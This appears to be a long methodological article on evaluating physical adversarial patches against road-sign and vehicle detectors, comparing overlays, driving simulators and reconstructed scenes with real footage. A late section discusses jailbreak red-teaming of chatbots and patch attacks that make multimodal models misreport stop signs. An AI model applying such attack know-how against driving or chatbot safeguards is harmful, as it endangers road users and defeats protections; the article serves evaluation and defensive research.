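The group concluded that patches are less effective against road signs than researchers had believed. That is fair for a single small patch, since the smallest added only 11 to 18 percentage points to the failure rate. But two large patches added 46 to 54 points, and the group notes that they cover about as much of the sign as the patches in the stop-sign studies by Eykholt's and Zhao's groups. So the benchmark doesn't contradict the high success rates in those studies.

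The group also retrained the detectors on pictures with patches, a defense called adversarial training. The smallest patch then raised the failure rates of Faster R-CNN and YOLOF by less than two percentage points. DINO failed on 9.4 percent of clean signs but only 1.8 percent of patched ones. The group suspects DINO overfitted to some of the patches. If it learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, its low failure rate on patched signs might not hold for patterns that look different.

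In a second version of the benchmark, the group sorted the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, and compared the results with those of a simpler digital test. In that test, software rotated one clean drawing of each kind of sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it onto street photographs. With the smallest patch, the conditional success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73.1 percent on the drawings and 39.2 percent on the photographed signs. Against YOLOF, the rates were 88.6 and 38.9 percent, respectively.

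The detectors missed nearly the same share of clean signs in both tests, so a difference in clean detection does not explain this gap. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 19.8 percent of the drawings and 20.2 percent of the photographed signs. A more likely reason is that all drawings of a stop sign are identical apart from their position and rotation, so a patch has to work across much less variation. The kinds of sign that were easiest to attack as drawings were also not consistently the easiest in photographs, so a test with a simple overlay can give the wrong ranking of signs by vulnerability as well as the wrong success rate.

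Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When the group left out the lighting step, the success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN. The choice of geometric method had a smaller effect.

Even with this step, the rendered patches have some advantages over printed ones, since they have no printing errors and may be sharper than the sign beneath them. However, the photographs don't show how large a sign is, so the group assumed one standard size for each kind. If the software treats a 24-inch stop sign as a 36-inch one, it draws a ten-inch patch across 28 percent of the sign's width instead of 42 percent, which probably makes the attack look weaker.

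### Driving simulators

A simulator built on a game engine renders the entire image. The most common one in driving research is CARLA, an open-source program that lets testers set the weather, the position of the sun, the traffic and the camera's path. They can also render exactly the same view with and without a patch.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used CARLA to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. For each attack, the researchers rendered three objects under the same combinations of ten kinds of weather, three places, two camera heights, eight directions and five distances, which makes 7,200 pictures per attack. They also rendered clean objects and objects with random noise as controls.

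Their success rate is the drop in the share of objects detected, divided by the share detected without the attack. A fall from 80 to 40 percent therefore scores 50 percent, and so does a fall from 40 to 20 percent, although the attack gain in percentage points is twice as large in the first case. Readers need the detection rate without the attack to tell such results apart.

Some patterns for cars scored above 70 percent and others below 20 percent, while most attacks on pedestrian detection scored below 20 percent. Lian and colleagues suggest that the car patterns did better because they had been optimized for three-dimensional surfaces, whereas most pedestrian attacks started from a flat patch. The benchmark tests all attacks under the same viewing conditions, but some still have an advantage because camouflage over a whole car covers far more of the picture than a patch on a shirt, and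 because some patterns were designed for detectors more like the ones in the test.

How a patch is added to the simulator also matters. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) describe a common shortcut in which the engine draws a plain green panel and other software pastes the patch over it afterward. The patch is still an overlay, so it doesn't respond to the scene's light, and an error of a few pixels at the corners can change its appearance from one frame to the next. In their own system, the pattern is part of the object's surface, so the engine lights it together with everything else.

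The group tested 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of scene and object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm. In 14 of the 100, the detector couldn't find even the clean object. The group excluded these and counted 40 successes in the other 86, or 46.5 percent. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54 percent.

They also tested fixed patterns on a simulated Audi in nine conditions of weather and light, with the camera in one elevated position. The detector, DETR, had a perfect average precision of 1.00 for the unpainted car in all nine conditions, and 0.00 for the car with the group's designed pattern. But a random pattern also reduced the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine, including dusk and night, so the results show a clear benefit from the designed pattern only in the other four. With four other camera paths at noon, three of them moving, the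 average precision for the designed pattern rose to 0.71, so the attack was much weaker than the fixed view had suggested.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

3D Gaussian splatting combines the look of a real place with some of the freedom of a simulator. Testers photograph the place from many positions, and software works out where the camera was for each picture. The software then fills the space with many semitransparent colored blobs, called Gaussians because they fade from the center outward along a bell-shaped curve. Each blob has a position, size, stretched shape and opacity, and its color can change with the viewing direction.

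To draw a view, the computer projects the blobs onto a flat picture and blends them, with nearer blobs partly covering those behind. It compares the result with the photograph from the same position and adjusts the blobs until the two look alike. After doing this for all the photographs, it can draw views from positions where nobody took a photograph. Testers can then add a patch to one surface and see how it looks from new distances and angles, as Yuan and Zhang do for flat patches in mostly static scenes.

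The reconstruction keeps the light and shadows of the original photographs, so testers can't simply switch from noon to dusk. It is also less reliable far from the original camera positions, where surfaces may look smeared or stray blobs may float in the air. Smearing can weaken a finely detailed patch and lower the success rate, but it can also make the detector miss the object regardless of the patch, which raises the raw success rate. A control rendered from the same positions without the patch helps to separate these effects.

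### Which way the missing effects push the result

Most physical effects that a substitute for the road leaves out would have damaged the adversarial pattern, but many would also have made the object harder to detect. When a hiding attack is scored by its raw miss rate, leaving out the damage to the pattern pushes the rate up, while leaving out the added difficulty of detection pushes it down.

| Missing effect | Why the success rate may be too high | Why it may be too low |
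|---|---|---|
| Print color | The pattern keeps colors that a printer can't reproduce | Unlikely |
| Glare | Reflections would have hidden part of the pattern | They would also have hidden part of the object |
| Exposure errors | Overexposure would have washed out the pattern | Darkness would have hidden the object |
| Blur | Fine detail in the pattern would have disappeared | Small, distant objects would have become harder to find |
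| Lens faults | Soft, distorted edges of the picture would have altered the pattern | They would also have altered the object |
| Compression | Small color differences in the pattern would have been lost | Small objects would have lost detail too |
| Bending | Creases in paper or clothing would have distorted the pattern | Unlikely |
| Obstruction | A branch or an arm would have covered the patch | It might have covered the object instead |

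For an appearing attack, leaving out these effects usually makes the result too high, because there is no real object for the detector to miss. Testers can also imitate some of the effects. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) simulated obstruction in CARLA by masking random parts of the patch.

A clean control removes many ordinary misses from the score, but it doesn't correct for an object that is too easy to detect. Suppose a patch lowers a detector's confidence by 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. In a simulator with clear air and a sharp picture, the clean car scores 0.95 and the patched car 0.65, so the detector still finds it and the attack fails. On a hazy road, the clean car scores 0.7 and the patched car 0.4, so the attack succeeds. In this case the simulator's raw rate, conditional rate and attack gain all understate the attack.

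The opposite can happen if a detector trained on photographs is less certain about computer-drawn cars, because even a weak patch may then hide them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoided this by training its detectors on CARLA pictures before attacking them. That should make the clean control easier, but the results then describe detectors adapted to the simulator, which may respond differently to a patch on the road.

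### Gaps in images, scenes, dynamics and timing

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. It warns against treating a whole experiment as either simulated or real, because a real car can drive among virtual traffic and a real control computer can process simulated pictures. For an attack test, it helps to separate four kinds of gap.

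A gap in the images means that the same scene produces different pixels in simulation than in reality, for example because the simulated patch has the wrong colors. This directly affects the frame-level success rate. A gap in the scene means that the simulated street itself differs from the real one, for example because the sign stands at the wrong height or a parked van that blocks the view is missing. The images may still be realistic, but the test covers the wrong views.

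A gap in the dynamics is a difference between how the simulated vehicle and the real one move. If the simulated brakes are too strong, the detector's success rate on a fixed set of pictures stays the same, but the simulated car may stop at a sign that a real car would pass. A gap in timing arises when the simulated camera, computer or brakes react sooner or later than the real ones. At 30 miles per hour, leaving out a delay of a tenth of a second gives the simulated car an extra 1.3 meters to stop.

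Researchers have studied some of these gaps more than others. Of the 235 studies, 84 dealt only with how the vehicle senses the scene and 21 only with how it responds to commands. Only two of the methods for reducing the gap modeled the timing of the computer hardware. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images don't always change how a car behaves, while a small timing error can reverse the result near the braking limit.

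A simulator can mislead in two ways. It can give false confidence by missing failures that would happen on the road, or raise false alarms by showing failures that would not. For example, a test gives false confidence if a patch fails in the simulator but works when printed. False confidence is usually worse for a safety team because it leaves the weakness in place, while a false alarm leads to extra testing.

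### Why the same simulated run can end differently

Repeating a simulated drive with the same settings doesn't always give the same result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions and events. Possible causes include random numbers and the order in which the computer schedules tasks. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other possible causes, including physics calculations, image rendering, variation in how long a neural network takes to run, and communication delays.

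In a closed-loop test, such differences can grow. If the computer is busy and the detector receives a picture slightly late, the car starts to brake slightly late, and the next picture comes from a different position. Two runs with the same settings may also have different traffic. This difference is hard to trace because, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene.

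Estimates of how often repeated runs of the same simulated test give different results vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which this potentially affected a third of CARLA driving scenarios. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found inconsistent outcomes in 1 to 5 percent of its test cases, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded those cases. Discarding them would be a mistake in an attack test, because even a weak patch could change the outcome when the car only just stops or only just fails to.

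It is better to repeat both the clean and the attacked runs and report how much each varies. Fixing the random numbers and making the simulator wait for the driving software at every step can reduce the variation, but may hide delays that a real car would have. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and giving priority to results on which they agree.

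Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this variation between runs as a separate problem from the reality gap, since a simulator could give identical results every time and still be wrong. Repeating runs reduces only the random error. If a patch succeeds in 40 percent of 1,000 independent simulated runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but that margin doesn't include error from a simulator that renders the patch's colors too vividly. Agreement between simulators doesn't rule out such errors either, because the simulators may share them.

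### Matching the substitute to the question

Overlays are useful for discarding weak designs early. A patch that fails at full contrast and sharpness will rarely do better in print, provided the test used realistic sizes and a clean object that was not unusually easy to detect. Success in an overlay is much weaker evidence that a patch will work in print, as the results for drawn road signs show.

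Street photographs with fitted patches are the better choice for comparing detectors, defenses or patch sizes on real signs. They include thousands of different signs in real light, but they are separate pictures, so they can't show whether a car approaching a sign would recognize it in time.

Simulators are useful for tests that need many controlled views, such as comparing two attacks under identical conditions or finding the angles and weather in which a patch fails. They are also the safest place to look for dangerous driving behavior. With a reconstructed scene, researchers can similarly test the effects of distance and angle at one real place, such as a junction. Results are most convincing when the differences are large and still appear with another detector or renderer.

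None of these substitutes can estimate the real risk by itself, even with perfect pictures, because conditions occur at different frequencies in the test than on the road. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80 percent of simulated runs in clear weather and 10 percent in each of nine other kinds of weather. With equal numbers of runs in all ten, the average success rate is 17 percent. For a region with clear weather 60 percent of the time, the same results give an average of 52 percent.

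## Checking a simulated result against real footage

Testers can check a simulator by repeating a small part of the test with a real camera. The footage they need depends on what the simulator must get right. It may be the success rate, so that an attack that works in 40 percent of simulated views also works in about 40 percent of real ones. It may be the failure regions, meaning the distances and angles at which the attack fails. Or it may only be the ranking of several attacks.

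A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it halves every success rate, it still gets the ranking right. If its rates are too high at long range and too low at short range, the average may be right even though the failure regions are wrong.

### How to make matched pairs

A matched pair is a real and a simulated image of the same scene and attack from the same camera position. Without pairs, testers can't tell a fault in the simulator from a difference in the views. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a scale model car had success rates of 66 to 73 percent, lower than in simulation. The researchers mainly blamed CARLA scenes that did not replicate the physical ones, but the print, the camera or the small model could also have weakened the attack. Hartnett and colleagues similarly suspected that their printed patches failed because they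 appeared at a different scale from the digital ones.

With a scene rebuilt from photographs, the steps are:

1. Photograph the scene without the patch from many positions and rebuild it.
2. Print the patch and attach it to the real object. Place the same pattern in the rebuilt scene, at the same size and in the same spot.
3. Photograph the patched object from many distances and angles, including some where the attack should fail.
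4. Estimate where the camera was for each photograph and which way it pointed. Software can do this by finding the same details in several pictures and working out which camera positions fit them all.
5. Render the patched scene from each of these positions, with the same field of view and resolution.
6. Run the same model on both images of each pair, with the same cropping and confidence threshold.
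7. Sort the pairs by distance and angle, and compare the results in each bin.

For hiding and untargeted attacks, testers also need pairs without the patch so that they can compare the attack gain in simulation and in reality. They should film the patched object in light similar to that of the original photographs.

The second step is harder than pasting a patch onto a picture, because a pattern can look right from one position while floating slightly in front of the sign. The error shows only when the camera moves. Yuan and Zhang start from a single picture of the patched object. They recolor the blobs that already form the object's surface and add new ones, held close to the surface, to reproduce the pattern's fine detail. Without the new blobs, the average error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333. When the new blobs could drift off the surface, the error in the original view fell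 slightly, to 0.115, but the geometry became less accurate in other views.

Testers should take test photographs from the kinds of camera positions they will use in the simulator. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rendered views were much worse away from the original camera path than between the photographs taken along it. This difference changed which reconstruction method performed best.

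### Results from seven scenes

Yuan and Zhang used matched pairs to validate AdvScene, their system for testing patches in rebuilt scenes. They chose seven objects, one per scene: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. Each scene had about 305 images, for roughly 2,100 in all. The attacks were targeted, and Yuan and Zhang used the same classifier, a Vision Transformer, to compute the patches and to score them.

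The researchers also tested an image-plane overlay. For each camera position, they warped the flat patch and pasted it onto the same clean rendering that AdvScene used.

The printed patches worked in 45.26 percent of the real photographs. The success rate was 45.96 percent in AdvScene and 51.72 percent with the overlay. The table shows the rates by distance and by angle from head-on, with each method's error in percentage points.

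| Distance | Angle | Physical | AdvScene | Overlay | AdvScene error | Overlay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% | −4.0 | −12.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% | +1.5 | +27.4 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% | −0.2 | +59.7 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% | +3.0 | −16.2 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% | +4.4 | −1.8 |
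| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% | −5.3 | −11.3 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% | +17.5 | −10.8 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% | +14.6 | −11.9 |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The largest error is in the close, steep views, where the real patch almost never worked but the overlay succeeded in 59.85 percent of images. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the usual weakness of overlays, which is that the patch still looks front-facing when seen from the side. An overlay with more accurate perspective might match the real footage more closely.

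Beyond 3 meters, AdvScene's success rates were about 70 percent too high, and the overlay's were closer to those in the real footage. The researchers suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. But the overlay used the same backgrounds and camera positions, and its rates were too low, so the difference between the two methods must come from how they drew the patch.

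In the physical tests, patches viewed from steep angles worked in 0.19 percent of photographs taken within 1 meter, but in 66.89 percent of those taken from 1 to 3 meters, the highest rate in the table. The two distance ranges probably contain different mixtures of objects, which could explain the gap. The study gives no results for individual objects, so the low rate within 1 meter may reflect only one or two of them.

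### Why 99.30 percent agreement is misleading

The headline result is that AdvScene agreed with the physical test by 99.30 percent. Yuan and Zhang define this "consistency" as

1 − |rendered success rate − physical success rate|

The two overall rates differ by 0.70 percentage points, which gives a score of 99.30 percent. The same formula gives the overlay 93.54 percent, even though it was off by almost 60 points in one of the eight bins.

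Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall rates. AdvScene's success rates were too high in the two distant bins and too low in three of the nearer ones. The cancellation also depends on how many images each bin holds, and the same system would have had a lower overall score with more distant images. None of the underestimates exceeds 5.3 points, so they could not have offset the large overestimates if more than about 30 percent of the images had come from beyond 3 meters.

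A fairer summary is the mean gap, which is the absolute error averaged over the eight bins. It is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the overlay. A method that predicted the overall physical rate of 45.26 percent in every bin would have a perfect headline score but a mean gap of 20.5 points. The overlay was therefore hardly better than a constant guess at showing where the patches work, while AdvScene was much better. Without the two distant bins, AdvScene's mean gap falls to 3.1 points.

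Some robot studies report the average signed error. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which compares simulated and real tests of surgical robots, defines the mean bias error as the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. This shows whether a simulator tends to overestimate success, but positive and negative errors can cancel. Over the eight bins, the mean bias error is +3.9 points for AdvScene and +2.8 for the overlay, so the overlay looks better by this measure.

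### Do the same images succeed?

Even equal success rates within one bin don't show that the attack succeeds in the same images. To find out, testers have to count the four possible outcomes of each pair. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Attack succeeds in the rendering | Attack fails in the rendering |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds in the photograph** | 35 | 10 |
| **Attack fails in the photograph** | 10 | 45 |

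The real and simulated attacks both succeed in 45 percent of cases, and 80 of the 100 pairs have the same outcome. In ten pairs only the real attack works, so trusting the simulator would give false confidence, and in another ten only the simulated attack works, which is a false alarm. But if the simulated attacks had succeeded at random in 45 percent of cases, the success rates would still have been equal, and about half of the pairs would have agreed by chance.

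Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here, it is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.6. A value of 1 means every pair agrees, and 0 means the pairs agree no more often than expected by chance.

Yuan and Zhang report success rates for each bin but not these four counts. Their consistency score is the highest share of agreeing pairs possible given the two rates. In the bin covering 1 to 3 meters and 15 to 45 degrees, the rates were 48.96 and 53.40 percent, which gives a consistency score of 95.56 percent. The actual share of agreeing pairs could be anywhere from 2.4 to 95.6 percent. In the close, steep bin, the only possible share is 99.8 percent, because the attack almost always failed in both simulation and reality.

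Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, compared individual detections in ordinary driving scenes without patches. They rebuilt the scenes with a neural network that learns to draw new views, then ran the same detectors on real and rendered images from the same positions. They scored each set's detections as if the other set's were the correct answers, and averaged the two scores to get the "detection agreement". This shows whether a detector makes the same mistakes on both sets. The agreement fell with distance, which fits AdvScene's weaker results beyond 3 meters.

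Two real photographs taken from the same position may give different results, so perfect agreement between simulation and reality isn't a realistic goal. In one motionless arrangement, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's detector found the bare vase in 404 of 500 frames, which means the results from two frames picked at random would differ about 31 percent of the time. Testers can take two photographs from each position and use the agreement between them as a benchmark for the simulator.

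### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang want a patch test to produce a map of where the attack works. They call this region the operational envelope. If θ stands for one set of viewing conditions, and *S*(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

*E* = {θ : *S*(θ) = 1}

In AdvScene, θ consists of nine numbers. Three describe the camera's orientation, three describe its position relative to the object, and three describe the zoom and the image's horizontal and vertical shift.

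For each scene, the researchers varied nine numbers one at a time over 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each value, which gives 2,457 views. These views lie along nine lines through the envelope, all starting from the view for which they had computed the patch, so they leave out most combinations of changes. A patch that works at twice the original distance, or at an angle of 30 degrees, may still fail when both change together.

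The researchers tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from many sides, and in 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Targeted attacks on the CO3D objects worked best near the original view and became much weaker as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera had less effect, because the same area of the patch remained visible. For road signs, the range of views in which the attack worked was often lopsided, since a car passes a sign on one side. This range also differed between the two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, even for identical views.

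These maps need more caution than the validation score suggests. Yuan and Zhang say they concentrate on short and medium distances, where AdvScene and the photographs agreed best. But a car almost always sees a roadside sign from more than 3 meters away, where AdvScene's rates were too high. The matched pairs also covered only targeted attacks on one classifier, while the driving maps show hiding attacks on detectors. The evidence for the shape of the envelope near a household object is good, but the road-sign maps still need their own matched pairs.

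### A colored lamp and its digital copy

In their 2024 study of a patch among household objects, Schack and colleagues compared real changes with digital imitations of them. They measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP) over the objects in the scene, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

Changing the patch's angle and size had fairly similar effects in simulation and in real footage. In both, the patch still worked when turned sideways or tilted backward or forward by up to about 40 degrees, but it lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane. Larger patches were also stronger in both. The digital patch had a stronger effect throughout, so the simulation matched the real trends but overestimated the size of the effect.

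Lighting was harder to simulate. Overexposure and some colors of light made the printed patch fail, but the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. Changing the hue digitally disrupted the patch only slightly, and at different hues from those that made the printed patch fail.

The group then trained a small neural network to choose the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would make a picture taken in normal light resemble the scene under the colored lamp. The detector's mAP was still 0.40 in the real picture and 0.14 in the digitally adjusted one, so the attack looked far stronger digitally.

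One likely reason is that the four settings change the whole picture in the same way, while real surfaces each reflect colored light differently. The network also had only 23 images for training, with four more for validation and one for the final test. A renderer that models light and materials might match real footage more closely.

Interpreting the two mAP figures also requires control results without a patch. When the group changed only the hue, the detector's results without a patch fluctuated in the digital pictures but not under the real lamp. Some of the difference between 0.40 and 0.14 may therefore come from the digital color change rather than the patch. The study shows that matching a picture's overall color can fail badly, but it used a single indoor scene and two old detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, so it doesn't show how large the error would be on a road.

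### Can a simulator rank attacks?

A wrong success rate matters less if testers only want to know which of several attacks is strongest. *APRICOT* found many of the same trends in digital overlays and photographs of printed patches, including which detectors were easier to fool. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches reduced YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.98 to 0.77. The same patches in print reduced them to 0.88 and 0.93. The printed patches had only about a fifth to a quarter of their digital effect, but YOLOv3 was still more affected than Faster R-CNN.

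The attack that works better in digital tests can also be the weaker one in real footage. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* compared a patch on a car's roof with printed strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests on one street, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by an average of 81 percent and the roof patch by 71 percent. With real parked cars in the sun, the roof patch reduced it by 75 percent on a gray car and 72 percent on a white one, while the strips reduced it by only 57 and 25 percent.

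Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the roof patch keeps its position on the car, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with the car. When they repeated the digital test, the strips again reduced confidence more than the roof patch did. But the roof patch was already slightly more effective by mAP, where lower is better for the attacker, at 5.98 percent against 7.46 percent for the strips. Whether the ranking reversed therefore depends on the measure, and testers should choose one before comparing patches.

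Larger comparisons come from robotics, where researchers rank control models instead of attacks. Nishizawa and colleagues tested two models on each of three tasks in three rebuilt scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated runs per model. In eight of nine comparisons, the model that did better in simulation also did better in reality, although simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 31.4 percentage points. In the ninth, the real robot succeeded in eight runs with one model and seven with the other, so the real ranking was uncertain.

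The group also checked whether picture-quality scores could identify unreliable rankings. The five scoring methods were right in 28 to 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been right in 35. Good picture quality therefore doesn't remove the need to compare the model's behavior on simulated and real footage.

With more than two attacks, testers can use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of attacks that the simulator puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found a tau of 0.60 for five robot models, so the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly. A random ranking of five models would do at least this well about 12 percent of the time.

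Tau counts all ranking mistakes equally, but swapping two attacks with real success rates of 50 and 52 percent does little harm. The mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of each mistake. For each attack, testers find the attacks that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these differences over all attacks. A score of zero means the simulator made no ranking errors.

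A simulator that ranks models correctly under one condition may not do so under another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot models in three simulators and on real hardware. The ranking from one simulator, VLA-Arena, matched the real ranking perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the light or blurred the picture. VLA-Arena also exaggerated how much the models' performance suffered when objects were moved. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, and another simulator, REALM, reproduced this. REALM also had the best average ranking score, but small differences are uncertain because there were only five real runs for each combination of model, task and change.

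### The footage each test needs

| Question | Real footage | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is the success rate right? | Runs with and without the patch, with the mix of distances, angles and light expected in use | Difference in success rate or attack gain, with a margin of error |
| Are the failure regions right? | Matched pairs from several objects in every bin, including views where the attack fails | Error in each bin and the counts of the four outcomes |
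| Is the ranking right? | Several attacks and a control pattern, filmed from the same positions in the same light | Kendall's tau or mean maximum rank violation |

Testers can check the success rate without matched pairs, but pairs make the comparison more precise. In the example with 100 pairs, the difference between the two success rates has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for 100 photographs and 100 renderings from unrelated positions. Both figures assume that the images are independent. If the images come from only a few objects, testers should resample whole objects to estimate the margin.

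To check where an attack fails, testers should take most photographs near the distances and angles where it begins to fail in simulation, because more head-on views won't show whether the simulator puts that boundary in the right place. They should also photograph several objects in each range of distances and angles, so that differences between ranges don't merely reflect differences between objects, such as a book and a stop sign.

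A ranking test needs more attacks, but not necessarily more images of each. A random ordering of two attacks has a 1 in 2 chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 120 for five. Showing the patches on a screen, as Bagley and colleagues did, makes the extra ones quick to film.

If the simulator's error is consistent, testers can sometimes correct for it. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 percent of 10,000 simulated views from beyond 3 meters, and matched pairs from that range show that the simulator's rate is 15 points too high. A better estimate of the real rate is 25 percent. Its margin of error comes mostly from the pairs, so rendering another 10,000 views would barely reduce it. The correction applies only to patches, models and lighting similar to those in the pairs.

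## Reporting a result that others can compare

A patch with a 65 percent success rate may not be better than one with a 40 percent rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support conclusions drawn from comparing success rates. Their subject is red teaming of generative AI, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. Much of the argument also applies to filmed attacks.

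### When two rates can be compared

The claim that one patch is better extends beyond the trials behind the two rates, so it depends on the quantity each rate is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. For a hiding attack, the estimand could be the chance that a certain detector misses a stop sign in a random frame taken in daylight from 5 to 45 meters away.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to measure. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its estimand.

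Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for a rival. The researchers generated one answer to each harmful request for the rival, but for their own method they generated 392 under various settings and judged only the most promising one. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a chatbot plain requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Another study had reported a success rate of 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same chatbot.

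If one good frame is enough for success, a filmed attack can appear to work because of the detector's ordinary errors. A detector that falsely reports a stop sign in a random 1 percent of frames with no patch in view will do so at least once in 92 percent of 255-frame approaches. An appearing attack scored this way therefore needs a control run without the patch, scored by the same rule.

A patch left beside a road also has many chances to work. If each passing car has an independent 1 percent chance of missing the sign, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of 392 cars will miss it. A driver may care about the chance for each car and a road authority about the chance of at least one miss, but these are different measures and can't be compared directly.

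A measurement can be invalid because its test cases are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A filmed test has the same problem if it includes frames shot at a distance where the detector can't find even an unaltered sign.

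It can also fail because the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognizes) × α + (share of failures the judge counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80 percent of cases on both. On the first system, the judge counts 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. On the second, it counts 76 percent of successes and 16 percent of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46 percent.

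This matters more when people judge footage by eye, or when a language model is the judge, than when a program compares a detector's boxes with the known position of a sign. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested patches meant to make general-purpose AI models report a stop sign in a street scene. GPT-4o rated how closely each model's answer matched the intended one, and was also one of the models under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models favor their own answers, so the success rate for attacks on GPT-4o may be biased. But none of the twelve models had any successes on clean digital pictures, which suggests that GPT-4o rarely reported a success where there was none.

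Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct such problems afterward without very detailed logs. For a filmed test, the most useful log is the video and the model's output for every frame.

### Three attacks rebuilt without their code

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild RP2, SIB and FTE for their tests of commercial cars because none of the three attacks had public code. They worked from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They first compared the rebuilt attacks' success rates with the published ones, using the same detectors and distances. Later they tested the rebuilt attacks from 0 to 30 meters and on six other models.

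| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt, original distances | Rebuilt, 0–30 m | Published transfer rate | Rebuilt transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 47.5% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

At the original distances, RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, while SIB did 24 points better. Wang and colleagues think the most likely causes are differences in the settings and real-world pictures used to search for the pattern. The print, camera, light or copy of the detector may have differed too. The comparison doesn't include how often the detector missed without the attack or how much results varied between recordings, so ordinary misses or chance could also have contributed.

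A different choice of frames is a less likely explanation. The rebuilt SIB's rates in the five distance ranges up to 25 meters average 84.5 percent, so the rebuilt figure probably comes from those ranges. The lowest rate is 56.6 percent, between 5 and 10 meters, and the next lowest is 82 percent. For these rates to average 60.5 percent, about 85 percent of the counted frames would have to come from the 5-to-10-meter range.

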